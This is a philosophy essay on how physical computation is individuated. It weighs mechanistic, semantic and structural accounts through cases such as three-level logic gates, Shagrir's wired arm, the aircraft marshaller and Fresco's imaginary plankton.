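Michael Rescorla thinks content matters to some computations and not others, and he accepts that a machine can manipulate meaningless strings. But in his review of *Physical Computation* he complains that Piccinini gives too little attention to representation where it does matter. People build computers to do arithmetic, and on Rescorla's view a machine can add numbers only if its states represent numbers. Piccinini can say that the machine operates on numerals, which describes what happens inside it but doesn't explain why people wanted it.

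Rescorla's more serious objection is that the study of minds does not need a description that leaves out both content and neurones. Psychologists already describe perception by what it represents, such as the shapes and sizes of objects, and neuroscientists describe the neurones involved. Rescorla also notes that Piccinini takes nearly all his examples from artificial computers.

Neuroscience does offer at least one candidate, which Shagrir discusses for a different purpose. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bar at a particular angle, but respond less if a bar at another angle appears on top of it. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that activity in neighbouring cells reduces each cell's response, and described the effect with a normalization equation. Researchers have since found that the equation fits other parts of the nervous system, and that different species implement it differently.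 The equation contains no terms for a particular kind of tissue or for anything in the outside world.

Mazviita Chirimuuta uses this example against the mechanists. She argues that the equation applies so widely because normalization lets neurones transmit more information, and that this explanation doesn't cite causes inside a mechanism. If she is right, not every computational explanation is mechanistic. But her example also suggests that medium-independent descriptions are of some use in the study of brains, which Rescorla doubts.

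Piccinini also argues that scientists can't just assume that states have content, and must explain content in other terms. Rescorla replies that "virus" and "interest rate" appear in good explanations, though biologists and economists have no analysis of them in other terms. He is right that psychologists can use the notion of content without waiting for a theory of it. That doesn't show that computation requires content, and he doesn't claim that it does.

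### Does function do all the work?

Shagrir argues that the mechanistic account relies mainly on teleological function to exclude systems that don't compute. A stomach is a mechanism, and it follows some rule, as almost everything does. Like any physical system, it can also be described without mentioning what it is made of. So it fails to compute only because its function isn't to carry out the process described in that way.

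This is less damaging than it sounds, because the function itself has to be medium-independent. We can ask whether a system would still do its job if we changed the medium and kept the pattern. A laptop that used pulses of light instead of voltages could be just as useful to its owner, but an animal would starve if its stomach put plastic beads instead of food through the movements of digestion.

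Shagrir imagines a stomach with certain equilibrium points that help keep the animal healthy and that we could describe without chemistry. He thinks we still wouldn't say that the stomach computes. Piccinini could answer that reaching an equilibrium isn't the same as processing an input by a rule. If part of the gut did process signals by a rule, we could reasonably say that it computes. This isn't far-fetched, since the gut has its own network of neurones.

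Shagrir asks why, if survival is a goal for an animal, avoiding collapse can't be a goal for a galaxy. Galaxies use energy to remain stable, and they produce new stars. The arrangement of their parts, which we can describe geometrically, presumably helps them last. Piccinini's definition mentions only the goals of organisms, but Shagrir can fairly ask why goals should be limited to organisms.

Biologists also need a line like this if they want to say that hearts are for pumping but nothing in a galaxy is for anything. So the problem isn't specific to computation, although Piccinini still needs to solve it. He has a second reason to exclude galaxies. Even if a galaxy's geometry helps it last, the galaxy need not be taking in vehicles, changing them by a rule and putting out others.

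The immune system is a less clear case. Some researchers describe the connections among its parts in medium-independent terms, and those connections help the body attack invaders. Shagrir points out that scientists don't always describe immune networks as computing, and are especially likely to when they think of the networks as processing information. That gives some support to a link between computing and meaning, but divided usage isn't strong evidence for either theory.

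Shagrir's best case is Marr's edge detector. Piccinini thinks its function is to compute the mathematical function that Marr describes. Shagrir asks why its function isn't instead to produce representations of edges from representations of light. The animal benefits from finding edges, and computing the mathematical function helps it only by finding them.

Piccinini can accept both functions. A heart has the function of contracting and the function of delivering oxygen, and it delivers oxygen by contracting. Similarly, the visual system can detect edges by computing the mathematical function. We need only the narrower, mathematical description to classify it as a computing system.

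But the broader function explains why the narrower one contributes to survival. Shagrir adds that Piccinini, in a paper with Alex Morgan, described a representation as an internal state with the function of tracking something outside the system. If that is right, the facts that give a visual process its computational function may also make its states representations. Piccinini can still define computing without the word "represent", but he can't assume that the facts he relies on are unrelated to representation. This leaves open whether those facts have to be facts about meaning.

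### Maley's dilemma

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, thinks medium independence is the problem with the mechanistic account. He asks which comes first, the rule a system follows or the claim that its vehicles are medium-independent.

Suppose we find the rule first, by seeing that a system's outputs depend on only some physical properties of its vehicles, and then infer that the vehicles are medium-independent. Neurones pass this test if their responses depend on voltage and not on, say, colour. But a cylinder lock also passes, because it opens only if the key's ridges have the right heights in the right order, whatever the key's colour or temperature. Since the lock's function is to respond to keys in this way, it computes.

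Now suppose medium independence comes first. A computer scientist can specify an abstract machine without mentioning anything physical, so any device built to that specification is medium-independent by definition. But brains aren't built to a specification, and although neuroscientists can find equations that fit a neurone's behaviour, those equations don't show that the medium doesn't matter. Maley concludes that Piccinini must either count far too many things as computers or give up his grounds for saying that brains compute.

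Piccinini and Bahar argued for this by pointing out that spikes are much the same whether they carry signals from the eyes or the ears, and that silicon circuits could produce them too. Maley replies that the similarity shows only that different causes can produce the same kind of spike. The silicon circuits show that spikes are multiply realizable, but so are corkscrews, and Piccinini doesn't think corkscrews compute.

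Fuentes answers with the 2020 definition. He grants that a lock computes if we describe its function as letting in only people with the right pattern, since a device with that function could use magnetic cards instead of keys and an electromagnet instead of a bolt. He says this doesn't ruin the account, because it doesn't follow that Maley's other examples compute too. One is a lawn sprinkler whose output depends only on water pressure and the position of its nozzle. Fuentes says it doesn't compute because its usefulness hardly depends on exactly how fast it turns.

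That isn't the best reason, since a farmer might need a sprinkler that turns at precise speeds. The mousetrap suggests a better one. The sprinkler's job is to deliver water, and it would be useless if it delivered the same pattern in voltages. Maley notes that some sprinklers spray other fluids, such as chemicals for putting out fires, but those jobs also need a particular kind of fluid.

The same reasoning gives a way out of the dilemma. We can find out whether the medium matters to a system's job without a specification, by asking which changes of medium would leave the system's contribution to an organism's goals intact. For neurones this is a difficult empirical question, but the answer doesn't depend on how we have chosen to describe them.

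Control devices are still a difficult case for the definition. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine with spinning weights, which rise as the engine speeds up and partly close a valve. Maley argues that the governor satisfies the definition, since only the speed and angle of its parts matter. Piccinini and Bahar deny that it computes because it never converts its signals into an internal medium used only for computing. Maley replies that the definition doesn't require this, and that adding the requirement would come dangerously close to requiring representation. He is right about the definition, but his second point is doubtful, because we can describe how a microphone converts sound into voltage without deciding whether the voltage represents anything.

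### The same gears in a car and a computer

Maley's hardest case for Piccinini comes from analog computers. A car's differential gear lets the wheels on opposite sides turn at different speeds when the car turns a corner. Engineers used the same kind of gear in mechanical analog computers to do arithmetic. Maley argues that Piccinini can't count one gear as computing without counting the other, because both respond to the same property by the same rule. He thinks the only difference is that rotation represents the value of a variable in the computer but nothing in the car.

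The two gears also differ in what could replace them. The car's gear has to turn the wheels, so if we replaced it with a circuit that produced matching voltages, the car wouldn't move. In the analog computer, such a circuit could work just as well as the gear, provided the rest of the machine could use its output. So only the computer's gear has a medium-independent function.

Maley could reply that the computer's medium is irrelevant only because its users want to know a number, which they can read as easily from a voltage as from a shaft. He would be right about this machine, because its function depends on its users' goals, and those goals depend on what its states mean to them.

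But this isn't true of every computer. Someone may want a machine to alphabetise nonsense strings, perhaps to test its speed, and not care whether it uses voltages or gears. Maley says that even a sorting program must process representations, though he doesn't explain what a nonsense string would represent. His view also has a serious drawback as a theory of computation. He accepts that a physical machine that turns meaningless strings into other meaningless strings by Turing's rules isn't computing, because there is nothing that it computes.

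Piccinini's account has a drawback too, since it probably counts locks, and perhaps governors, as computers. But Maley's proposal that computers are mechanisms that process representations may not do better. If a representation is a state with the function of tracking something, then the position of a governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Both approaches correctly count laptops as computers and exclude stomachs, but they have trouble with simple devices in between.

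So we can distinguish clear cases of computing from clear cases of not computing without saying what any state represents. We do have to say what the systems are for, and for some of them, such as calculators and perhaps eyes, explaining that fully will involve meaning. Drawing this distinction also leaves open which computation a system performs. Shagrir's three-level device is a computer on Piccinini's account because it has a medium-independent function, but that doesn't settle whether one gate computes AND and the other XOR, or both compute OR.

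## When two systems perform the same computation

Shagrir's three-level device fits two logical descriptions, and he uses content to choose between them. Joe Dewhurst agrees with Shagrir and Sprevak that nothing physical makes a gate an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but he denies that the gate's computation is either AND or OR. He says it is the full pattern of physical transformations, meaning which output voltage the gate produces for each combination of input voltages. People assign truth values later, when they decide what to use the gate for.

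Suppose a machine contains two gates that work at 0 and 5 volts. If both inputs to a gate are the same voltage, it outputs that voltage. If the inputs differ, the first gate outputs 0 volts and the second outputs 5. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the first gate computes AND and the second computes OR. If we swap what the voltages stand for, the first computes OR and the second computes AND. But we can tell the gates apart by their voltages without deciding what the voltages stand for, and Dewhurst thinks this is enough to individuate their computations.

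Dewhurst treats the three-level device the same way. Its full voltage table has three levels, and each of Shagrir's descriptions omits a distinction by treating two of them as one. Unlike Piccinini, who lets the computation vary with context, he lets context determine only which logical description is of interest. Egan similarly says in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that a device's computational description is fully determinate once we specify how the device behaves under different voltages.

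### The price of exact voltages

Dewhurst's proposal makes it hard for two systems to perform the same computation. A two-level adder and a three-level adder can both add one-digit binary numbers, but their voltage tables differ, so on his account they perform different computations. Dewhurst accepts this and says the adders are algorithmically equivalent, because people can use them for the same mathematical operation, but not computationally equivalent.

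If exact voltages determine what a system computes, even very small differences cause problems. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, compare a gate whose ranges are 0.1–0.5 and 0.6–1.0 volts with one whose ranges start at 0.11 and 0.61 volts. That hundredth of a volt would be enough to make their computations different. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, adds that even two AND gates in one smartphone, from the same manufacturer and blueprint, would compute different things. He also describes a hydraulic AND gate whose low range is a water flow of 0.1–0.5 litres per second and whose high range is 1–1.5. It has no voltages, so it can't share a voltage table with any electrical gate.

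Dewhurst acknowledged that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent, and he was unsure how best to respond. One option was to let experts decide which physical differences matter, as they do for circulatory systems, no two of which are exactly alike. The other was to accept the conclusion, at the risk of reducing his view to absurdity.

Neither option helps Dewhurst much. Computer scientists would probably say that the electrical and hydraulic gates perform the same computation, but many would say the same of the two adders, which Dewhurst wants to count as performing different computations. If he accepts the conclusion instead, he needs another notion to explain what two phones running the same program have in common. His notion of algorithmic equivalence could explain this, but it depends on how we label the voltages, so the same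 question about content would arise again.

### Counting levels instead of volts

Dewhurst also suggests that only differences a machine's processing components can detect are relevant. Dimitri Coelho Mollo builds his account on a similar idea. He groups voltages into equivalence classes, each containing the values to which a device responds in the same way. A gate with ranges of 0–4 and 5–10 volts has two classes, and so does a gate with ranges of 0–5 and 6–10 volts. Their tables are the same when written in terms of classes, and the hydraulic gate has the same table. Coelho Mollo's account thus restores equivalence across materials, but the two-level and three-level adders still differ because one has two classes and the other three.

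Fresco objects that Coelho Mollo first notices that a gate computes conjunction and then groups its voltages into these classes to fit. This seems too harsh. An engineer who had never heard of conjunction could still find the threshold by holding one input high, slowly raising the other and watching for a jump in the output.

Fresco and Miłkowski propose that two systems perform the same computation if they process the same number of distinct digits, have the same number of processing units and preserve the same relations between input and output digits. By these criteria, their two electrical gates perform the same computation despite the difference of a hundredth of a volt, and so does a hydraulic gate. The systems' parts need not be interchangeable. The IBM 709 and 7090 had the same circuit logic diagrams, but the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors, so nobody could simply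 move a part from one to the other.

The criterion about processing units can count two systems as different even when they have the same table. For example, engineers can make an AND gate from two NAND gates (NAND gives the opposite output to AND) by using the second to reverse the output of the first. Because this circuit has two units, it isn't equivalent under the criterion to an AND gate made in one piece. That is reasonable when we are asking how a system gets its result, but too strict when we only want to compare results.

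Fresco and Miłkowski agree with Coelho Mollo that the two adders perform different computations, because they process different numbers of digits. But they say that equivalence depends partly on whether the surrounding system responds differently to different voltage ranges. If everything connected to the three-level adder responds to low and middle voltages in the same way, it is no longer obvious that we should count three digits.

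Both repairs also have a problem with AND and OR that exact voltages avoided. To say that the electrical and hydraulic gates have the same table, we have to match their levels, and we can match them only by what they do. For example, we match the level that each gate emits when its inputs differ. But the same method matches an electrical gate that emits low voltage when its inputs differ with one that emits high voltage, if we pair low voltage in one with high voltage in the other. So if a hydraulic AND gate performs the same computation as an electrical AND gate, an electrical OR gate seems to perform it too.

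Fresco and Miłkowski can resist this when both gates are in one machine, because the rest of the machine determines which voltages count as the same digit. That argument isn't available when the gates are in separate machines. When they say the hydraulic gate's inputs and outputs correspond to conjunction, they have already assumed a labelling.

### One computation or two names?

Another response is to accept that the two gates perform the same computation. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their elements one to one so that every relation in one holds between the corresponding elements in the other. The tables for AND and OR are isomorphic because the two functions are duals. If isomorphic systems perform the same computation, a gate that fits both tables performs one computation with two names, so there is no indeterminacy about which computation it performs. Colin Klein appeals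 to isomorphism in "Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy", published in *Analysis*. Shagrir groups him with Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo among those who deny that computational theories include an interpretation of a machine's states.

Isomorphism handles Sprevak's gate well, but Shagrir objects that views of this kind don't settle how to group physical states. His two descriptions of the three-level device aren't isomorphic, so they can't describe the same computation. A defender of isomorphism can reply that we should ignore both groupings and compare full three-level tables. But then the two-level and three-level adders again count as performing different computations, because we can't pair two levels one to one with three.

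In *The (In)Determinacy of Computation* (2022), Andre Curtis-Trudel distinguishes computing AND from computing OR by treating computation as relative to a labelling scheme. He argues that a system has a unique computational identity once context has supplied a scheme, and that a system that implements several computations does so relative to different schemes. What a system computes can still be a matter of fact on this view, just as it can be a fact that a passenger is at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the track.

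Curtis-Trudel's account can give the usual answer in every case so far, but only if we choose suitable labellings. We could make an AND gate and an OR gate perform the same computation by labelling high as 1 in one and as 0 in the other. So when we compare two machines, something has to determine which pair of labellings to use. Shagrir can say that content determines this, and merely appealing to context doesn't rule that out.

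| Systems compared | Dewhurst | Coelho Mollo; Fresco and Miłkowski | Isomorphism | Curtis-Trudel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gates with slightly different voltages | Different | Same | Same | Same, if we label them alike |
| Electrical and hydraulic AND gates | Different | Same | Same | Same, if we label them alike |
| Two-level and three-level adders | Different | Different | Different, if we keep all three levels | Same, with the threshold at 5 volts |
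| AND gate and OR gate, with high as 1 in both | Different | Unclear, unless one machine contains both | Same | Different |

### Structure that survives relabelling

A recent defence of causal structure comes from research on consciousness. If a system's computations existed only relative to someone's labels, they would be a poor basis for its conscious experience. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that critics who make this complaint run together three kinds of choice:

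- **Labels.** Someone decides what to call a state, such as 0 or 1. This choice is arbitrary.
- **Partition.** Someone decides where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. Theory guides this choice, and experiments can show that it was a bad one.
- **Grain.** This is the level of detail at which to describe the system's states. Ma and Kanai think that the system's own responses to interventions can settle it, once someone has chosen the partition.

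Ma and Kanai call a property intrinsic if it stays the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they affect one another. By this test, it is intrinsic to a gate that it emits low voltage when its inputs differ, but not that high voltage is called 1. The choice between calling the gate AND or OR is therefore only a choice of labels, which puts their account close to the isomorphism view.

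Their account also offers a way to handle Shagrir's three levels. They mention effective information, which is how well interventions on a system distinguish what it does next, as one measure for choosing a grain. For a device without randomness, we can calculate it by setting every combination of inputs equally often and measuring, in bits, how varied the outputs are. Shagrir's pair of gates scores about 1.75 bits with all three levels, 1.5 bits with a single threshold at 5 volts, and 0.81 bits with the threshold at 2.5 volts. By this measure, the full three-level table is better than either of Shagrir's descriptions, whatever anyone uses the device for.

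That somewhat supports Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo's refusal to choose a threshold. But Ma and Kanai concede that other measures may support a different grain, and that choosing between measures is a theoretical decision. They also leave open whether a system's environment or purpose helps determine which computations it performs.

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma counted two states of a system as the same if they would lead to the same outputs under every possible series of future inputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) points out that this grouping is independent of observers once we fix the system's interface, but that it captures only behaviour at that interface. Every state of Chalmers's two zero-printing machines leads only to zeros, so the method reduces both machines to the same single state, even though only one of them tests for primes. To distinguish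 them, we have to include what happens inside each machine.

### Telling 0 from 1

Doherty (2021) argues in *Computational Individuation* that if structure alone doesn't distinguish AND from OR, it doesn't distinguish 0 from 1 either. She considers the second failure a worse problem for anyone who individuates computations purely by structure.

Her model is a puzzle about the two square roots of −1, *i* and −*i*. If we exchange them throughout the complex numbers, so that *a* + *bi* becomes *a* − *bi*, every truth about addition and multiplication stays true. Some philosophers of mathematics hold that a number is just a position in a structure. If they are right, *i* and −*i* seem to be the same number. But if *i* equalled −*i*, *i* would be 0, and its square would be 0 instead of −1.

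Doherty applies the same reasoning to a system with NOT, AND and OR gates. She uses De Morgan's laws to prove that AND and OR trade places when we exchange 0 and 1:

- not (*x* and *y*) = (not *x*) or (not *y*)
- not (*x* or *y*) = (not *x*) and (not *y*)

Swapping 0 and 1 turns AND into OR. If structure doesn't distinguish AND from OR, the swap preserves the structure, so 0 and 1 have the same role in it. Anyone who identifies digits by their role then has to say that there is only one digit, which would make binary computation impossible. Doherty allows that Dewhurst avoids this conclusion, because 0 volts and 5 volts are physically different, but only by giving up the idea that a machine made of something else could perform the same computation. She thinks Coelho Mollo can't avoid it, because his two equivalence classes could be swapped without changing their functions.

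The analogy is weaker than it looks, because exchanging *i* and −*i* preserves addition and multiplication, whereas exchanging 0 and 1 turns AND into OR. In a low-favouring gate, the two levels have different roles, since the gate outputs low when its inputs differ. Exchanging the levels would give the table of a high-favouring gate. So the gate's structure distinguishes its two levels, although it doesn't determine which to call 1. Doherty's objection applies only where the exchange changes nothing, as in a NOT gate, a majority gate or a circuit in which AND and OR gates occupy matching places.

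In *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, Doherty and Dewhurst (2022) answer Doherty's earlier objection. They accept that two digits can have exactly the same role but deny that this makes them one digit. The equal sides of an isosceles triangle mirror each other perfectly, and there are still two of them. Similarly, a binary machine needs two digits, but it doesn't matter which is 0.

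Doherty and Dewhurst look to the early work of the mathematician David Hilbert for a principled reason to say this. Hilbert held that a structure exists if the axioms defining it are consistent. If those axioms require two square roots of −1, then there are two, even if nothing in the structure distinguishes them. For computers, Doherty and Dewhurst propose that a physical computational structure exists wherever an abstract computational structure maps onto a physical structure. They admit that this restates the simple mapping theory and might imply that everything computes, but they suggest we could rank mappings by simplicity.

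That is a large concession, and the reply doesn't need to make it. A wire can't be at high and low voltage at once, so a NOT gate has two states whatever we call them. The same is true of high and low flow in a pipe. We can therefore count a machine's digits without tying its computation to one material.

### The same numerals in two number bases

Michael Rescorla argues in *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013) that patterns of digits are not enough to identify some computations. His example is a machine that takes two base-ten numerals and prints their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. Given "12" and "20", it prints "4". A physical duplicate belongs to a society that writes numbers in base thirteen, where "12" stands for fifteen and "20" for twenty-six. The greatest common divisor of those numbers is one, but the duplicate still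 prints "4", so it doesn't compute greatest common divisors.

Rescorla concludes that a machine can run a program about numbers only if its states represent the right numbers. He doesn't claim this about every program, as his vending machine example shows, so his position is pluralist.

Dewhurst could answer that the computation is what the machines do to their numerals, which is the same in both. Whether the printed numeral names a common divisor would be a separate fact about each society's notation. Rescorla can agree that the machines treat their numerals in the same way, but he argues that computer scientists also describe programs in terms of numbers, and that the two machines don't satisfy the same numerical descriptions.

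Lee defends a similar pluralism in *Mechanisms, Wide Functions, and Content* (2018). Fresco credits Lee with summarizing one argument for the semantic side. According to this argument, computations help explain how systems perform tasks, and a task, such as judging depth, is defined partly by its content, so content also individuates computations.

Fresco reports two replies to the task argument. Miłkowski says that tasks are often only effects produced in experiments, and that psychologists really want to explain capacities such as learning or depth vision. This doesn't help much, because we describe depth vision in terms of content too. Piccinini's better reply is that an explanation need not classify things in the same way as what it explains. The task argument therefore doesn't show that content individuates every computation that explains a task. Pluralists don't need that conclusion,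 but they still have to show that "same computation" has more than one useful sense.

### Which sameness the sciences need

In computer science, whether two systems count as performing the same computation depends on the purpose of the comparison. A technician replacing a chip has to know its voltages, because a part with the right logic and the wrong voltages won't work. Someone comparing the IBM 709 with the 7090 can ignore the hardware and look at the logic diagrams. Manufacturers often call a part a "positive-NAND" gate in their data sheets, where "positive" means that high counts as 1, as Curtis-Trudel's account would lead us to expect. Anyone testing a calculator has to know which base its numerals are in.

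Doherty and Dewhurst think engineers can live with indeterminacy. An engineer building a machine can stipulate which gate is AND. An engineer taking apart someone else's machine can discover only how an abstract structure maps onto the physical one, including any symmetries that make two labellings equally good. That seems right for a single gate. But if she is taking apart a rival's three-level adder, she wants to find out that it adds, and the mapping onto two OR gates fits its voltages as well as the mapping onto an adder does.

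It is harder to say which notion of sameness neuroscientists need. They can't use Dewhurst's in its strict form, because no two neurones are physically identical, so a finding about one would never apply to another. Fresco thinks Coelho Mollo's notion also fits their practice badly, because it separates what a system computes from what explains its behaviour. Researchers explain the locust's escape partly by saying that one of its neurones multiplies. Coelho Mollo would call this a mathematical explanation that depends on the neurone's computation but doesn't describe it. Both sides can accept the same voltage recordings, so making more of them won't settle the disagreement.

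How far findings carry over from one system to another could settle whether the two perform the same computation. Suppose that two circuits have the same pattern of levels, but one helps an animal see and the other helps it hear. If what researchers learn about noise, damage or learning in one circuit also holds in the other, they have reason to classify circuits by structure alone. Heeger's normalization equation fits circuits in many parts of the nervous system, which is some evidence for classifying them this way.

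Shagrir's example of Mary and Paul tests the opposite case. If findings about Paul's vision also hold for Mary's, psychologists need a notion of sameness that ignores the extra level of activity in her neurone. They can't tell from the neurone alone that this level should be ignored, so they would have to examine how the rest of her visual system responds to it, and perhaps what she is looking at.

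## Whether the outside facts that fix a computation are facts about meaning

Psychologists who looked beyond Mary's neurone could learn how other neurones respond to it, how those responses help her, or what its activity represents. Any of these facts might let them decide whether to ignore the extra level. Shagrir's argument for the semantic view requires the deciding fact to be what the neurone represents. His opponents can agree that a fact outside a component determines which computation it performs, but deny that this fact is about meaning.

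### One gate and two ways to wire an arm

In his January 2026 commentary on Egan's book, Shagrir imagines an arm with touch sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. The sensors feed a gate, S, which controls whether the arm moves. S emits a low voltage if both its inputs are low, and a high voltage otherwise.

We can connect S in two ways. Under wiring A, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. Under wiring B, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm.

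| Sensors pressed | Wiring A: S's inputs and output | Arm | Wiring B: S's inputs and output | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| one | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

S follows the same voltage table under both wirings, but to explain why the arm moves when it does, we would say that S computes OR under wiring A and AND under wiring B. Shagrir concludes that something outside S makes the difference, and he thinks the natural candidate is content. Under wiring A, high voltages represent pressure, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. Under wiring B, low voltages represent pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides. We use what the voltages represent to decide which of them to label 1.

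This matters to Egan because, if content is a gloss and helps determine what a system computes, then computation is partly a gloss too.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she answers that the outside facts are causal facts about how voltages affect what the device does, not about what represents what. They may make it natural to say that a voltage represents pressure, but in her view that description neither explains the arm's behaviour nor determines what S computes. She adds that once we specify how S behaves under different input voltages, its computational description is determinate.

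Egan is right about the arm. An engineer could fill in the table with a voltmeter, and the table accounts for everything the arm does in terms of pressure, voltages and movement, without reference to representation.

Her claim that nothing remains indeterminate is less convincing. She describes S as receiving high voltages in one scenario and low voltages in the other, but S receives both in each scenario. When one sensor is pressed, S gets one high and one low input and emits a high voltage, whichever way we have wired it. Specifying S's responses therefore gives the same table of input and output voltages in both scenarios, which doesn't answer Shagrir's question about which logical function S computes.

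Egan could answer him by letting the wiring help determine the function, but then what S computes would depend on facts outside S, a view she has resisted since the 1990s. She could instead say that S computes the same thing under both wirings and only the arm as a whole differs. This fits her comparison of mathematical content to a scale of measurement.

The contrast between causal and semantic facts is also less sharp than her reply suggests. In her 2014 paper, Egan describes theories on which a state represents something because of a causal link or an evolutionary function, which we can specify without mentioning meaning. Suppose a high voltage represents pressure just because pressure causes it. Then the causal fact about the wiring also gives the voltage its content. Egan rejects such theories, but Shagrir's supporters can accept one. So even if we can state the outside facts without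 the word "represent", we still need to know whether they fix the computation by fixing content.

### Piccinini's immediate surroundings

Piccinini thinks outside facts can help to fix a computation, but only facts about a mechanism's normal interaction with its immediate context (quoted in Harbecke and Shagrir 2019, *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*). For a computer, that means the link between pressing a key and the signal the keyboard sends, and a similar link at the output end. For a nervous system, the immediate context extends only as far as sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

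He compares this to photosynthesis. Plants absorb and emit many kinds of radiation, most of which do little for them. To find out which matter, a biologist has to see what happens when light of particular frequencies hits particular molecules. Similarly, if a three-level gate drives a motor that starts only at high voltage, we have a reason to group the low and middle voltages together without saying what any voltage represents.

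Shagrir objects that the problem returns for the whole system. Under wiring B, the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed, so the system computes AND if "pressed" and "moves" count as 1. It computes OR if "unpressed" and "still" count as 1, because the arm stays still if at least one sensor is unpressed. Piccinini isn't worried by this version. Fresco and colleagues report in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* that he thinks only observers swap labels, and that the real problem is how to group physical states.

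Harbecke and Shagrir's main example therefore involves grouping. An aircraft marshaller hears beeps through headphones. He raises one arm if he hears a beep on one side, and both arms if he hears beeps on both sides. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when both arms are up, and assume he is stretching if only one is up. On an aircraft carrier, one raised arm signals to helicopter pilots that a wheel isn't properly out, so they lift off again, and they do the same if both arms are up. Harbecke and Shagrir say that the marshaller computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier, although the beeps he hears and his arm movements are the same in both places.

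They make the same point with an arm that moves in proportion to a three-level gate's output, by less than 45 degrees, between 45 and 90, or more than 90. We can count these as three kinds of movement or treat everything below 90 degrees as no movement, and we can't determine which is correct by watching the arm.

Piccinini answers that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", the one that uses all the differences among their inputs and outputs. The marshaller would then compute a function with three outputs in both places. Fresco and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. The arithmetic unit of a computer's processor typically has more inputs than a given operation needs, and evolution doesn't necessarily produce efficient designs. These are good reasons to reject a universal rule, but they don't show that the marshaller does anything different on the carrier. We could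 also say that he always does the same thing and the pilots respond to it differently.

Even if Harbecke and Shagrir are right about the marshaller, they have shown only that a wider context matters. They also argue that the exact causal route is irrelevant, since the marshaller would perform the same computation if he sat in the tower and controlled a robot on the runway while two colleagues whispered "beep" in his ears. This is evidence against identifying the outside facts with particular physical connections. But the same signals make the pilots move in both versions, and we can describe that without saying what the signals mean.

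### What the plankton gains

Fresco and colleagues try to match the reach of Shagrir's account without using content. They distinguish proximal functions from distal ones, which lie further along a chain of effects. For a heart, contracting is a more proximal function than supplying cells with oxygen. To identify a computation, they start inside the system and consider its surroundings only if the inside leaves more than one candidate. They then consider proximal functions before distal ones.

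Their example is an imaginary plankton with two light receptors. It drifts if both are in darkness, swims upward if both receive bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. If we group darkness with dim light, and drifting with moving sideways, the plankton's visual system computes AND. If we group dim light with bright light, and moving sideways with swimming upward, the system computes OR.

Food lies near the surface, so when the plankton is feeding, only swimming upward helps. Fresco and colleagues say that its visual system then computes AND. When competitors crowd around, any movement away from them helps, so the system computes OR. The receptors and muscles work the same way in both situations, but the distal functions differ.

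The feeding case isn't as clear as they suggest. They say the plankton moves sideways in dim light as part of a random search. If searching helps it find food, the difference between drifting and moving sideways matters during feeding too, and we have less reason to group the two behaviors. The three-way description, which Piccinini would prefer, seems at least as good here.

The proposal also has odd consequences, which Fresco and colleagues accept. Suppose some of the plankton settle somewhere new, where the part that once used the AND computation now helps them without relying on the visual system's output. The visual system would then no longer compute, although its structure hasn't changed. Or suppose a physical duplicate of an evolved part appears by chance inside a plankton. The visual system wouldn't compute anything for that part until the plankton had benefited from the part for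 long enough. Two physically identical plankton could therefore perform different computations because their histories differ.

Anyone who already explains functions by history will be used to results like these. But not every historical theory of function can support this approach. According to Justin Garson, a trait's only function is its most proximal one, so a heart has the function of beating but not of supplying oxygen. If he is right, there are no distal functions to determine whether a system computes AND or OR. Fresco and colleagues reply that biologists routinely attribute both proximal and more distal functions to the same trait. The pancreas, for example, secretes insulin and thereby regulates blood sugar.

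### Are functions already meaning?

On teleosemantic theories, the most popular attempts to explain representation in natural terms, what a state represents depends on its function. So an appeal to distal functions might implicitly reintroduce content.

Fresco and colleagues answer that even on these theories, having a function isn't enough to make something a representation. Wings and legs have functions but don't represent anything. The theories add further conditions. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea require, among other things, one part that sends a signal and another that uses it. Kim Sterelny requires an ability to track the same distant thing by several cues, and Peter Schulte requires mechanisms that keep track of a feature as conditions vary.

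This is right about wings, but the plankton is a harder case. Its receptors send signals that its muscles use, and the arrangement has a function, so it partly meets Millikan's conditions. It probably fails Sterelny's, because it relies on light alone. Whether the plankton's states have content depends on which theory of content is correct, and so does the strength of the objection to Fresco and colleagues.

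Even if the plankton's states do represent something, it doesn't follow that what they represent fixes the computation. The distal function might fix both the computation and what the states represent. Fresco and colleagues say that their account is compatible with the semantic view but removes one of the main reasons for holding it, which seems fair. Shagrir argues largely by elimination that content fixes the computation, so an alternative that handles the same cases weakens his argument even if it doesn't refute his conclusion.

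The order of explanation matters most to philosophers like Coelho Mollo, who wants to explain representation partly through computation. His plan fails if computation must itself be explained through content. He can still hold that functions fix what a system computes, even the distal functions that teleosemantic theories use.

### Tucker: how a machine can compute wrongly

All of these proposals appeal to facts outside the system. Tucker (2018), by contrast, argues in *How to Explain Miscomputation* that which computation a system performs depends only on what is inside it. He starts from the fact that machines can miscompute, which means performing one computation when they should be performing another. A machine with a broken battery doesn't miscompute, because it doesn't compute at all. So a theory has to identify both the computation a faulty system performs and the one it should perform.

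Tucker holds that what a system actually computes depends on facts inside it, namely which differences in its inputs affect its outputs, while what it ought to compute depends on outside facts, such as a designer's intentions or evolutionary history. If an engineer wants a device that distinguishes three voltage ranges but builds one that distinguishes only two, the device miscomputes.

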